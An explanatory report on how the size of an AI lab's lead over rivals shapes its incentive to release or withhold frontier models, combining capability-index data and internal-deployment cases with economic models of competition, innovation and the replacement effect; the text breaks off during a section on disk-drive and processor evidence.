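# How the size of an AI lab's lead over its rivals changes its incentive to release models

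## What counts as a release, and how is a lab's lead measured?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best known in December 2026 are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). When a lab finishes training a model, it has to decide who can use it. A common claim is that this decision depends on how far behind the other labs are. According to this argument, a lab with close rivals has to release its best models or lose customers, while a lab far ahead can keep its best models for itself. The claim matters because outsiders learn most of what they know about AI from released models, and because a lab can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

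### Degrees of release

Labs normally start by using a new model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must already be in use for work there, which excludes models still in development. Some models go on sale after a few weeks of internal use. Others may only ever be used internally, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out.

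Under restricted access, a lab gives a model only to selected partners. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small set of cybersecurity partners. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not plan to offer the model for general sale, because broad access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers.

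General release means that any customer can use the model, either in an app or through an API, which lets the customer's own software call the model. A lab that publishes open weights goes further, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines, and the lab cannot take it back.

Actual launches are less clear-cut. OpenAI offered *GPT-6 Astra* to some organisations first and planned to give all paying ChatGPT users access within days. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the version for all users, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos as the version for organisations that apply and pass a check. So the same model can be on general release for some of its abilities and under restricted access for others.

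The meaning of "internal" is also disputed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects limiting it to models that only the lab uses. It counts any model that does privileged work inside a lab as internally deployed, whether or not the public can buy it, and keeps the word "unreleased" for models that outsiders cannot use. This objection is reasonable, because a lab can get more out of a model than its customers do even when both have the same one. Kwon and Casper describe staff versions of models that comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to write code and start training runs. For the question of what labs keep back, though, it is more useful to define an internal model as a trained model that only the lab's own staff and systems use.

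### What a release gains and costs

A lab can withhold its best model and still sell a weaker one. On April 16, 2026, nine days after it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 on general sale. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected labs to make this their normal practice, training a large model, keeping it, and using it to produce the cheaper models they sell. A lab therefore chooses how good a model to sell and when, and frequent launches are poor evidence that it is holding nothing back.

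By releasing a better model now, a lab can earn more profit than its current public model brings in, and keep business it would lose if a rival launched something better while it waited. But serving new customers takes computing power away from research, the release helps rivals, and launching takes work.

The extra margin from a release can be smaller than the headlines suggest, because the lab's existing model is already good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Fable 5.2 would not be appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, for most purposes, but would be better on difficult, complex or long tasks. If that is right, the extra money comes mainly from customers with such tasks.

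Field and colleagues asked their interviewees about models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Loss of competitive advantage came up in 12 of the 25 interviews as a reason to keep such a model internal, since a rival could use it to speed up its own work. Limited computing power came up in ten. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1,000,000 in salaries, in which case selling that computing to the public at close to cost would be a poor use of it. The spread of capabilities came up in six interviews, including through distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

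In ten interviews, participants raised financial pressure as a reason to release models. A startup founder argued that holding a model back is expensive for companies that need to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. These are opinions from August and September 2025. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and many were recruited because they already worked on self-improving AI, so their reasons are more informative than the counts.

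The amount of computing a release takes away from research also varies. A new model that replaces an old one may need less computing for each answer. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 at a lower price than its predecessor and reports that it generates text up to 30% faster. If the new model does need less, the release diverts computing from research only to serve any additional demand it attracts, and a lab that can rent more chips may not have to give up any research.

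Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model would add $200 million of margin over the next quarter and that the three costs of releasing it total $600 million. Suppose also that a better launch by a rival in that quarter would cost the lab $1 billion of business unless the lab had released first. If a rival is close behind and the chance of such a launch is 60%, releasing is worth $800 million before costs ($200 million plus 60% of $1 billion), so the lab should release. If rivals are far behind and the chance is 5%, releasing is worth $250 million, so the lab should wait. But if the extra margin alone were $700 million, the lab should release however far ahead it was. A lead reduces the gain from releasing before a rival, but not the extra margin. It may also raise one of the costs, since rivals that are far behind have more to learn from the model.

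Waiting here means releasing later, not never. The lab can redo the sum every month, and a rival's announcement can change the answer overnight.

### Measuring a lead

A lead can be measured as a capability gap, the difference in ability between two models at one moment on a given measure. The most common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Single benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) stop being informative once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale that covers several years of models.

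The index fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each benchmark, which gives the expected score for a model at each level of the index. In its simplest form, the curve is expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep curve, a few extra points of capability raise the score a lot, so models soon approach the maximum score. On an easy benchmark that the leading models have already mastered, the same few points make no visible difference. A number on the index therefore means little by itself. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

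A lead can also be measured in time. The calendar lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. This is closer to what a lab needs to know when deciding whether to wait, but it is a forecast. Observers can measure only how long ago the leader passed the follower's current level, and that figure overstates the calendar lead if the follower is speeding up.

Converting points into months requires a rate of progress, and that rate has changed. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In September 2026, it put the average increase since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Even recent conversions vary considerably. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 more than eight months apart, and their scores differ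 by a little under nine points. Yet Epoch AI equates the average eight-point gap between open-weight models and the closed models they trail with only four months, because the best closed models had improved unusually fast in early 2026.

### The standings in December 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Epoch AI's November 11 newsletter gave it a record 174 on the index, above the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By November 17, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) treats them as the top two models on the index. Anthropic's five-point lead over the models OpenAI had on sale equaled about four months of progress at the average rate, but it lasted at most eight days.

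Small differences on the index are unreliable. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, written when the model was new, gave its score as 166, three points below the later figure, probably because Epoch AI re-estimates the scale as results come in. The uncertainty ranges are also wide. In Epoch AI's data for mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 scores 161, with a range of 158 to 169, and GPT-5.5 Pro has almost the same score and range. Some of that uncertainty is probably common to all the top models, in which case the difference between two of them is better known than either score, but a gap of two or three points is still weak evidence about who is ahead.

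A lab's lead also depends on the kind of work being measured. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index and scored a record 170 in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Other tests from November show the same pattern. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but rated it poor at software engineering. Another testing firm, Artificial Analysis (2026), ranked the same model second on its composite index. A lab might be ahead in the skill that sells best and behind in the skill that most helps its own research, and these would push its release decision in different directions. A model that ranks first on an index also can't necessarily do a whole job. Hong tested both leaders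 and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for an employee.

Long leads have been rare. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

### Leads that outsiders cannot see

All of these figures compare models that outsiders can test. A lab deciding whether to release a model also knows about its unreleased ones, and the best available estimate is that these are weeks to months ahead of its public models. Delaney and colleagues collected the main cases. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had access to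 GPT-5 three weeks before the public did, and OpenAI may well have had it for longer.

At 14 points a year, three weeks of progress is less than one point on the index, six weeks is between one and two, and six months is seven. Most internal leads would therefore be small if progress were steady, but it comes in jumps, so a model a few weeks from release can be well beyond anything on sale. On a version of the index restricted to cybersecurity, Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The estimates also cover only models that labs eventually disclosed, and Axios reported in November 2026 that both OpenAI and Anthropic hold models far more powerful than their public ones.

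Of these cases, GPT-4 was kept internal the longest and had the longest public lead, which is consistent with labs holding models back longer when their lead is larger. But this is only one case, and OpenAI spent those months on safety testing that it might have done even with a smaller lead.

An internal advantage of weeks to months is about as large as the public leads between the top labs, so the public ranking cannot show which lab is actually ahead. The labs do not know either, because each can see only its own internal models and everyone's public ones. Released models generate user reports, outside research and press coverage, and rivals can study them directly. Kwon and Casper point out that internal models produce no such signals, and competitors learn only what the developer chooses to disclose.

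A lab acts on the lead it believes it has, and it can easily overestimate that lead. Suppose two labs have equally good public models, and each has an internal model that is two months better. If each compares its own internal model with the other's public one, both will believe they are two months ahead, and both will underestimate the chance that the other launches first. A more careful lab would assume that its rival also has a better internal model, but it would have to guess how much better. What a lab does learn about a rival's model also goes out of date quickly. For example, Epoch AI's cybersecurity scores cover an early internal version of Mythos Preview and the version that partners received in April, which was much stronger.

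## Why do firms innovate more when a rival is close?

Economists studied how close rivals affect innovation long before frontier AI labs existed. Most of them looked at how much firms spend on research, not when they sell the results, but their work is the most careful account available of why a firm with a close rival should act differently from one that is ahead.

In the 1940s Joseph Schumpeter argued that competition weakens the incentive to innovate, because rivals soon compete away the profit from anything new. Competition authorities generally argue the opposite, that firms innovate to stay ahead of rivals. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) presents a model in which both arguments hold, but for different firms. In the model, competition discourages innovation by a firm that is behind and encourages it in a firm that is level with its rival.

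### The step-by-step model

Each industry in the model has two firms that make the same product. The firms are either level, with equally good technology, or one step apart. A firm that is behind has to draw level before it can take the lead. Customers spend a fixed total of 1 on the product. A leader has lower costs, so it can set a price that the follower cannot match. The leader earns a profit of π and the follower earns nothing.

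The number Δ measures how hard two level firms compete. Each earns (1 − Δ)π, which is half of π if they collude perfectly (Δ = 0.5) and zero if they undercut each other until neither makes a profit (Δ = 1). A level firm that gets one step ahead earns π, a gain of Δπ, so the harder level firms compete, the more each gains by getting ahead. This is the escape-competition effect. A follower, however, gains less from catching up as Δ rises, because it would earn only the shrinking profit of a level firm.

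Firms move up by doing research. A firm that puts in effort n succeeds n times per period on average, at a cost of n²/2, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. A follower also catches up by copying, at a rate h and at no cost.

How much effort will each firm choose? Write n0 for a level firm's effort and m for a follower's. When effort costs n²/2, a little more of it costs n per unit, and a firm keeps adding effort until that cost equals the value of the step it might win. So n0 is also what it is worth to be a leader instead of level, and m is what it is worth to be level instead of behind. Firms in this version do not discount the future. In that case the current profit, minus research costs, plus the expected gains and losses from changing position, has to come to the same amount in all three positions:

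- Leader: π − (m + h)n0. It earns π and runs the risk that the follower catches up.
- Level firm: (1 − Δ)π + n0² − n0m − n0²/2. The terms are its profit, its expected gain from getting ahead, its expected loss if the rival does so first, and its research cost.
- Follower: (m + h)m − m²/2. It has no profit, only the hope of catching up and the cost of trying.

Setting the first two equal cancels the terms with m and leaves n0²/2 + hn0 = Δπ, so n0 = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h. Setting the last two equal gives m = √(h² + n0² + 2π) − h − n0. More competition (a higher Δ) raises n0, which lowers m.

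For simple numbers, let π be 1, which is the upper limit of what a leader can earn, and let h be 0.1.

| | Δ = 0.5 (collusion) | Δ = 1 (full competition) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of each level firm | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| Effort of a follower | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Effort of a leader | 0 | 0 |
| Share of time the firms are one step apart | 70% | 81% |
| Steps per period, including catching up | 1.09 | 1.00 |

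Level firms work much harder under full competition, but the industry as a whole advances slightly more slowly. One of the level firms soon pulls ahead, and the industry is left with a leader that does no research and a follower that has little to gain from catching up. Whether total innovation rises or falls with competition depends on which effect is larger, and that depends partly on copying. With h = 0.4, the same formulas give 1.11 steps per period at Δ = 0.5, 1.13 at about Δ = 0.7 and 1.11 again at Δ = 1. Innovation first rises with competition and then falls, which is the inverted U the paper is famous for. If h is above about 0.66, innovation keeps rising up to full competition.

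The inverted U relates innovation to how hard level firms compete, although people often cite it as if it related innovation to the gap between firms. In the model, two firms together put in much more effort when they are level than when one leads. Level firms put in a combined 1.81 units under collusion and 2.64 under full competition, compared with 0.68 and 0.52 for a leader and a follower.

### Leaders that can pull further ahead

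Most of that difference comes from the leader doing no research, which follows from an assumption in the model. Aghion and colleagues assume that when a leader innovates again, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology. If the leader paid for more research, it would still be only one step ahead, so it does none. They made this assumption because it let them solve the model exactly.

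If a leader can get more than one step ahead, it can have a good deal to gain from further research. Suppose that customers spend 1 in total, each step cuts costs by a fifth, and a leader charges a price equal to its rival's cost. One step ahead, the leader keeps 0.20 as profit. Two steps ahead, its costs are 0.64 of its rival's and it keeps 0.36, so the second step is worth 0.16. The first step is worth 0.20 to a level firm under full competition, but only 0.10 to a level firm that was colluding. So if competition between level firms is soft, a leader may gain more profit from its next step than level firms gain from theirs. Later steps add less, because the leader can't keep more than customers spend, and the tenth adds less than 0.03. The incentive to do research therefore weakens gradually as the lead grows, rather than dropping to zero as soon as one firm is in front.

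An earlier version of the model, in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2001), had no limit on how far ahead a firm could get. In that version, the escape-competition effect almost always outweighed the discouraging effect, so more competition meant faster growth. A little imitation almost always helped growth too, because it brought firms level more often, but too much reduced growth.

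In another group of models, innovation is a race for a single prize, such as a patent. The best-known result, from Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983), is that a tiny head start can be enough to end a race. If both firms know who is ahead and the follower has no way to overtake, the follower drops out at once, because it would be spending money on a race it is bound to lose. The leader can then slow down to the pace it would have chosen with no rival. But if the follower can leapfrog the leader, for example by speeding up before the leader notices, both firms keep racing hard. Harris and Vickers, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), studied races in which progress depends partly on luck. In several of their models, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes.

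In all of these models, firms do the most research when they are close together. The models differ in which firm cuts back when the gap widens. In the 2005 step-by-step model it is the leader, by assumption. In the patent-race models it is mainly the follower, and the leader relaxes once the follower has given up. The important question for AI labs is whether a follower can still overtake the leader. Recent experience suggests that it can, at least among the top few labs, since OpenAI caught up with Claude Fable 5.2 within days. Labs also cannot see each other's internal models, so it is harder for a leader to be sure that a follower has dropped out. AI development has no agreed finish line, so a lab that loses one round can usually compete in the next, as long as it still has money.

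### Evidence from patents and profits

Aghion and colleagues tested their model on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. The data covered 354 combinations of industry and year, because some industries had too few firms in some years. They measured innovation by the average number of patents per firm, giving more weight to patents with more citations. They scored competition by firms' average profit margin, counting the cost of capital as a cost. A score of 1 means no profit, and a score of 0.95 means a margin of 5% of sales.

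Patenting rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95 and then fell. That was also the median score, so many industries were on each side of the peak. Research spending followed the same pattern, but far fewer firms reported it, and the result was not statistically significant.

Profit margins are a risky measure of competition because innovation itself changes them. A firm with a successful new product earns more, which makes its industry look less competitive. "Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" therefore uses changes in competition caused by privatizations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market, and orders from the British competition authority. These policies reached different industries in different years, mostly for reasons that had little to do with how innovative an industry was. The estimates barely changed, and innovation peaked at a competition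 level of 0.94 instead of 0.95.

Using the same data, the paper also compared each firm's productivity with that of the most productive firm in its industry. Industries whose firms were closer together patented more at every level of competition, and their inverted U was steeper. Gaps were also wider in more competitive industries, as the model predicts. This evidence on distance matters more for leads than the inverted U does, but it compares whole industries, and something else about the industries with closer firms might explain their patents.

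In *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman refitted the data, partly because the original study used a quadratic curve, which has to turn down somewhere even if the true relationship only levels off. He used two straight lines joined by a smooth bend, so that the second line could slope up, down or not at all. It sloped down in all 4,000 of his simulations. However, the inverted U shows up clearly only after adjusting for some industries always patenting more than others. Without that adjustment, the evidence for a curve is very weak.

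Gelman's conclusion was still lukewarm. In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), he pointed out that the result depends on assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry. An earlier draft, *Reanalysis of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), noted that the fitted curves explain very little of the variation in patents. He also doubted that patent counts measure innovation well. Some of the data are odd, such as the surprising number of patents held by furniture makers.

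Results from outside Britain are mixed. Hashmi (2013) studied listed manufacturers in the United States and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation, with no upward part. When he extended the model to allow leads of more than one step, the relationship could be positive, negative or an inverted U, depending on how close together the firms were. He suggested that the British and American results might differ because British firms were closer to one another, or because the data differed. However, Cavenaile, Celik and Tian (2023), in *Are Markups Too High?*, found an inverted U in US data using several measures of innovation.

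*Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) reviews these attempts. It lists supporting evidence from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France, and contrary evidence from Sweden, Japan and the United States. A Spanish study found that competition increased innovation, perhaps because followers there had to innovate to stay in business. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well", and that the relationship between competition and innovation is on average more positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so she is not a neutral judge of it, but the finding that the relationship is more positive than negative does not especially favor the original model.

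Data on individual firms give mixed support to the model's prediction that leaders innovate less. Cavenaile and colleagues found that a firm's innovation rises with its sales relative to others in the industry up to a point and then falls, as one would expect if firms with a very large lead ease off. But Griffith and Van Reenen describe earlier work they did with Richard Blundell, which found that British firms with a larger market share innovated more than their smaller competitors. The two findings are compatible if few of the British firms were dominant enough to have passed the point where innovation starts to fall. Either way, leaders clearly still put some effort into innovation, and market share is only a rough guide to which firm has the better technology.

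### Tests that change the gap itself

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can decide at random which firm is ahead, which they can't do with ordinary business data. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, turned the step-by-step model into a game and paid players, mostly students in Zurich, according to their results. In each pair, a leader earned 200 points a round and a follower earned nothing. Level players earned 100 points each in the version without competition, and nothing in the version with full competition. Players could buy a chance of moving up a step, at a price that rose steeply with the size of the chance. Followers had 30 percentage points added to their chance for free, to represent copying.

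In the first experiment, 86 players each chose an opening investment for two situations, starting level and starting behind. After each round the game ended with a fixed probability, either 10% (a long game) or 80% (a short one). In the long game, full competition led players starting level to choose a chance of success about 10 percentage points higher than without competition, an increase of 35%. It led those starting behind to choose a chance about 6 points lower, a fall of 20%. In the short game, the chance was about 6 points higher for players starting level and about 11 points lower for those starting behind, a fall of 42%.

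These percentages imply that in the long game under full competition, level players bought a chance of roughly 38%, while followers bought 24%. Without competition the figures were nearly the same, at about 28% for level players and 30% for followers. So people tried harder when being level earned them little, not simply because they had a rival alongside. If the same is true of AI labs, two labs with equally good models that sell to different customers, or that both have more demand than they can serve, may feel much less pressure than their positions on a capability index would suggest.

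A follower that catches up under full competition still earns nothing, but it is then one step from the lead. That position is worth more if the game will go on for a while, which would plausibly explain the difference between the long and short games. A lab that expects to run out of money next year is in a situation similar to the short game.

The second experiment had 118 players and ran for 50 rounds, with no limit on how far ahead a player could get. Pairs made more progress as competition increased, with no inverted U. The better player in each pair ended on an average level of 11.7 without competition, 12.2 with some and 13.5 with full competition. Pairs with both players on the same level also became rarer as competition increased, which matches the model. Neither experiment settles what leaders do, because the first didn't let leaders invest, and players in the second had reached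 their positions through their own choices and luck.

Drug development offers a test with real companies. Since 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration has given a "breakthrough therapy" label to drugs in development that appear much better than existing treatments. When one company's drug gets the label, every other company working on the same disease falls a step behind. *Competition and Innovation Revisited*, by Garfinkel and Hammoudeh, examines how those companies responded, using data on 12,038 projects in the second phase of human trials between 2010 and 2021. It measures whether each project went on to the third phase, which is larger and more expensive.

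When few projects were competing to treat the disease, the breakthrough made rival projects about 50% more likely to advance than comparable projects elsewhere, but when many were competing, it made them 23% less likely to. Even in a crowded field, developers tended to continue if their drug was close to the breakthrough drug, meaning that it worked in at least one of the same ways. Companies with a lot at stake in a crowded field often started new projects on other diseases instead. Rivals did not seem to expect the breakthrough labels, since their projects had been advancing at normal rates beforehand and their share prices dipped slightly on the news.

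Garfinkel and Hammoudeh read these results as support for the 2005 model, and the results for followers mostly do support it. However, the speed-up in the quieter markets goes slightly beyond what the model strictly implies. In the model without discounting, a firm that falls behind always puts in less effort than it did when it was level with its rival, and it can move faster only if copying is easy enough. Perhaps the breakthrough showed rivals that a treatment for the disease could work. An AI lab might similarly learn from a competitor's launch that a certain ability is within reach and that customers will pay for it.

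### Research and release

The evidence supports the view that a close rival makes firms invest more in research, provided that being level with that rival hurts their profits. The claim about AI labs concerns when they release models, so it needs a separate argument. In the step-by-step model, a firm that succeeds in its research starts earning the leader's profit immediately. Every finished technology is already in use in the firm's product, so the model cannot show when a firm would hold one back.

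A level firm does extra research because it wants the leader's profit, and a lab can collect that profit only by selling something better than its rivals do. A lab that does research to escape competition will therefore have to release the result at some point. But the economic model doesn't rule out that the lab could respond to a close rival by working harder on its next AI model while keeping the current one internal for another three months. Separate literatures cover whether competition speeds up the launch of finished work, and the replacement effect, which is a firm's reluctance to displace profits it already earns.

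The model also leaves out one of the main benefits of secrecy, because it assumes that copying happens at the rate h whatever the leader does. A frontier lab can partly control h, since rivals can distill a released model but not an internal one. In the example with π = 1 and full competition, cutting h from 0.4 to 0.1 raises a level firm's effort from 1.07 to 1.32, because a lead is worth more when it is harder to copy. A lab in that position would have to trade off the profits from selling its model against the protection from hiding it.

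The data also don't measure releases directly. When a company moves a drug into a larger trial, the drug gets closer to the market, but the company is only deciding to pay for more testing and may never sell it. Patents are even further from a release, because a firm can patent an invention and never use it.

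## Why might a firm far ahead hold back a better product?

A firm with a large lead already profits from its current product. If it launches a better one, many buyers would have bought the old one anyway, so part of the new profit only replaces existing profit. Economists call this the replacement effect. It is the main theoretical reason to expect a dominant firm to be slow to introduce new products, and how much it matters depends on how likely a rival is to release a better product first.

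### What an invention is worth to a monopolist

Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compares a cost-cutting invention's value to a monopolist with its value to an outside inventor who can license it to a competitive industry.

Suppose customers buy 100 − P units a year at a price of P, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist does best by charging 80. It sells 20 units, earns 20 on each, and makes a profit of 400. An invention then cuts the unit cost to 50. The best price falls to 75, sales rise to 25 units, and profit rises to 625. So the invention is worth 225 a year to the monopolist.

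Now suppose that many competing firms make the product at a cost of 60. Competition keeps the price at 60, customers buy 40 units, and nobody makes a profit. The inventor can charge these firms a royalty of 10 per unit, but no more, because they could go back to the old method. The royalties on 40 units total 400. The same invention is worth 400 to someone with no existing profit and only 225 to the monopolist.

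The difference depends on how big the improvement is:

| Unit cost after the invention | Gain to a secure monopolist | Gain to an inventor in a competitive industry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 225 | 400 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 1.2 |

When the cost falls to 10, the inventor's best price is 55, which is below the old cost of 60, so the old method no longer limits what the inventor can charge. Economists call an invention this good "drastic". The two gains then differ by 400, the monopolist's old profit, and a still better invention would not widen the difference. In relative terms, the replacement effect is strongest for small improvements, so a lab far ahead would have more reason to hold back a minor upgrade than a big advance.

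Arrow was asking how much a firm would pay to get an invention. A monopolist that has already paid for the research only has to decide whether to launch, and launching would still gain it 225 before launch costs. The replacement effect therefore can't by itself make a monopolist shelve a finished improvement, but it does leave less profit to cover the costs of launching. If launching cost the equivalent of 300 a year, the outside inventor would launch and the monopolist would not.

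Arrow also used "monopoly" strictly, to mean that nobody else could invent, and no frontier lab is a monopolist in that sense. He considered a temporary monopoly, which other firms can attack with their own inventions, closer to competition.

### If a rival might get the invention

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied to Arrow in 1982. They pointed out that a monopolist also has to consider what happens if someone else gets the invention. Gilbert's *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) reviews their argument and the debate that followed.

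Suppose that a rival wins a patent on the cheaper method. It can charge just under 60, take all 40 units of sales, and leave the old monopolist with nothing. The monopolist would now earn 625 with the patent and zero without it, so it would pay up to 625 for the patent, while the rival would pay only 400. The monopolist would pay more because one firm that controls the whole market earns more than two competing firms earn together. This is called the efficiency effect.

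Most real cases are somewhere in between. Let p be the probability that the rival gets exclusive use of the invention if the monopolist does nothing. Without the invention, the monopolist expects a profit of 400(1 − p), so getting it is worth 625 − 400(1 − p) = 225 + 400p. When p is zero, this is Arrow's 225. When p is above about 44%, the invention is worth more to the monopolist than to the outside inventor. With a launch cost of 300, launching is profitable for the monopolist once p is above about 19%. This is probably the best formal case for the claim about AI labs, since a closer rival means a higher p.

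According to Gilbert, the argument works only if the firm that spends the most is nearly certain to win the patent, the patent keeps everyone else out, and there is no other way into the market. In 1983, Jennifer Reinganum dropped the first assumption and supposed instead that research only raises a firm's chance of success. She found that an incumbent then invests less than a challenger if the invention is drastic, because it has less to gain. In the example, if the cost falls to 10, the monopolist gains 1,625 + 400p, which reaches the challenger's 2,025 only if the rival is certain to succeed. For smaller inventions, either firm may invest more, and Gilbert notes that an incumbent may invest more than twice as much as a potential entrant.

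Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, finds that the replacement effect disappears if anyone can enter the race and the incumbent can commit to its research spending in advance. The incumbent then has more incentive to invest than any outsider. Roughly, the old product will become obsolete at about the same time whatever the incumbent does, so the incumbent gains nothing by trying to protect it.

### A head start instead of a patent

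AI labs have nothing like the patent in this example. A rival that trains an equally good model can sell it, no matter who launched first. As Gilbert points out, without exclusive rights the main benefit of being first is a head start.

Suppose the leader has the cheaper method ready, and a rival will launch the same method in six months whatever the leader does. Once both have it, competition pushes the price down to 50 and neither makes a profit. If the leader launches now, it earns 625 a year for six months, or about 313. If it holds back, it earns 400 a year for six months, or 200. The difference of about 113 is half a year of Arrow's 225. The 400p term drops out because the leader loses its old profit when the rival launches, whether or not the leader launched first.

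A close rival can even make launching less attractive. If a launch has a one-off cost of 150, it is worthwhile when the rival is a year away, because the gain is 225, but not when the rival is six months away, because the gain is then below 150.

Rivals rarely compete their profits down to nothing, though. Suppose instead that each firm earns 150 a year when they are level, and that a firm earns nothing while it is behind. A leader that held back would lose 150 a year for as long as it took to respond to the rival's launch. If it had a finished model that it could release within a month, it would lose about 13. If it still needed six months to train one, it would lose 75. Keeping a finished model in reserve is therefore much safer for a lab than falling behind in research.

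Launching first is worth more if it discourages rivals. Gilbert describes a case in which a second inventor would earn nothing, so no rational firm tries to be second, and the first has the market to itself even without a patent. But this only works if firms can see who has succeeded before they spend their own money, and AI labs often can't. Launches clearly haven't discouraged rival labs much. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to models from nearly all the labs. The leading model from each of four labs faced between 48 and 74 launches of comparable or better rival models while it was on sale.

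Launching first is also worth more if customers stay with whoever served them first. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used OpenRouter data on three launches in early 2025. Each time, use of the new model jumped and then leveled off within a few weeks, which suggests that many customers will move quickly. But Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed more popular than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it cost more and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60% to Gemini's 73%). Customers may have found Claude better in ways the benchmark missed, or they may have been slow to switch, in which case a lab that launches late may not win them all back.

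### Selling the old product too

In Arrow's model, a monopolist that adopts a new production method stops using the old one. A firm with a new product, however, can keep selling the old one, offering the new one to customers who will pay more and the old one to everyone else. Gilbert cites work by Shane Greenstein and Garey Ramey showing that, under some conditions, this lets a monopolist gain more from a new product than a new competitor would. The replacement effect is strongest when the new product makes the old one obsolete, but AI labs usually sell several models at different prices, so a new top model doesn't have to replace all the cheaper ones.

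Switching to a new technology can also be expensive, because firms often lose output when they adopt it (Holmes, Levine and Schmitz, 2008, *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions*). When General Motors put robots into its factories in the 1980s, many plants produced only a small share of their capacity for months. Japanese steel plants that adopted a new type of furnace in the 1950s and 1960s became 14% less productive at first and took three years to get close to their old level.

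Lost sales hurt a monopolist more because it earns more on each one. Suppose the monopolist in the example can't sell anything for the first two months after it switches. In the first year it earns 521 instead of 625, so its gain falls from 225 to 121 (46%). The same interruption reduces the outside inventor's gain from 400 to 333 (17%). Holmes and colleagues show that a long enough disruption can reverse Gilbert and Newbery's result, making the rival willing to pay more for the invention than the incumbent. An incumbent might also buy the rights and leave the technology unused.

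This probably matters less for AI labs, because they can leave the old model running. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers typically keep a model on sale for 16 months, so customers can test a new one before they switch. But if a lab is so short of computing power that it has to take every chip for the new model from the old one, it loses sales of the old model, much as a factory loses sales when it stops to retool.

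Zhang and colleagues also show how a fixed launch cost makes a lab save up improvements. In their model, a lab's technology improves at rate g, and its best internal model is ahead of its public one by Δ. Releasing the internal model would add G(Δ) to the lab's yearly profit and cost F once. With an interest rate of r, the lab should release when gG′(Δ) = r(G(Δ) − rF). The left side is what the lab gains by waiting a little longer for a better model, and the right side is what it loses by putting off the extra profit. A higher launch cost makes the lab wait longer and release a bigger improvement. The result holds for a lab with less than half the market. It treats rivals' models as fixed, so some of the delay before a launch has nothing to do with competition.

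### Evidence from disk drives and processors

The hard disk industry went through several generations of smaller drives. Only about half of the established firms ever moved to a newer generation, and those that did moved about two years later than new entrants. Cannibalization could explain some of this, since a firm's new drives would take sales from its old ones. But established firms could also have been slow because they were badly organized, or because changing cost them more.

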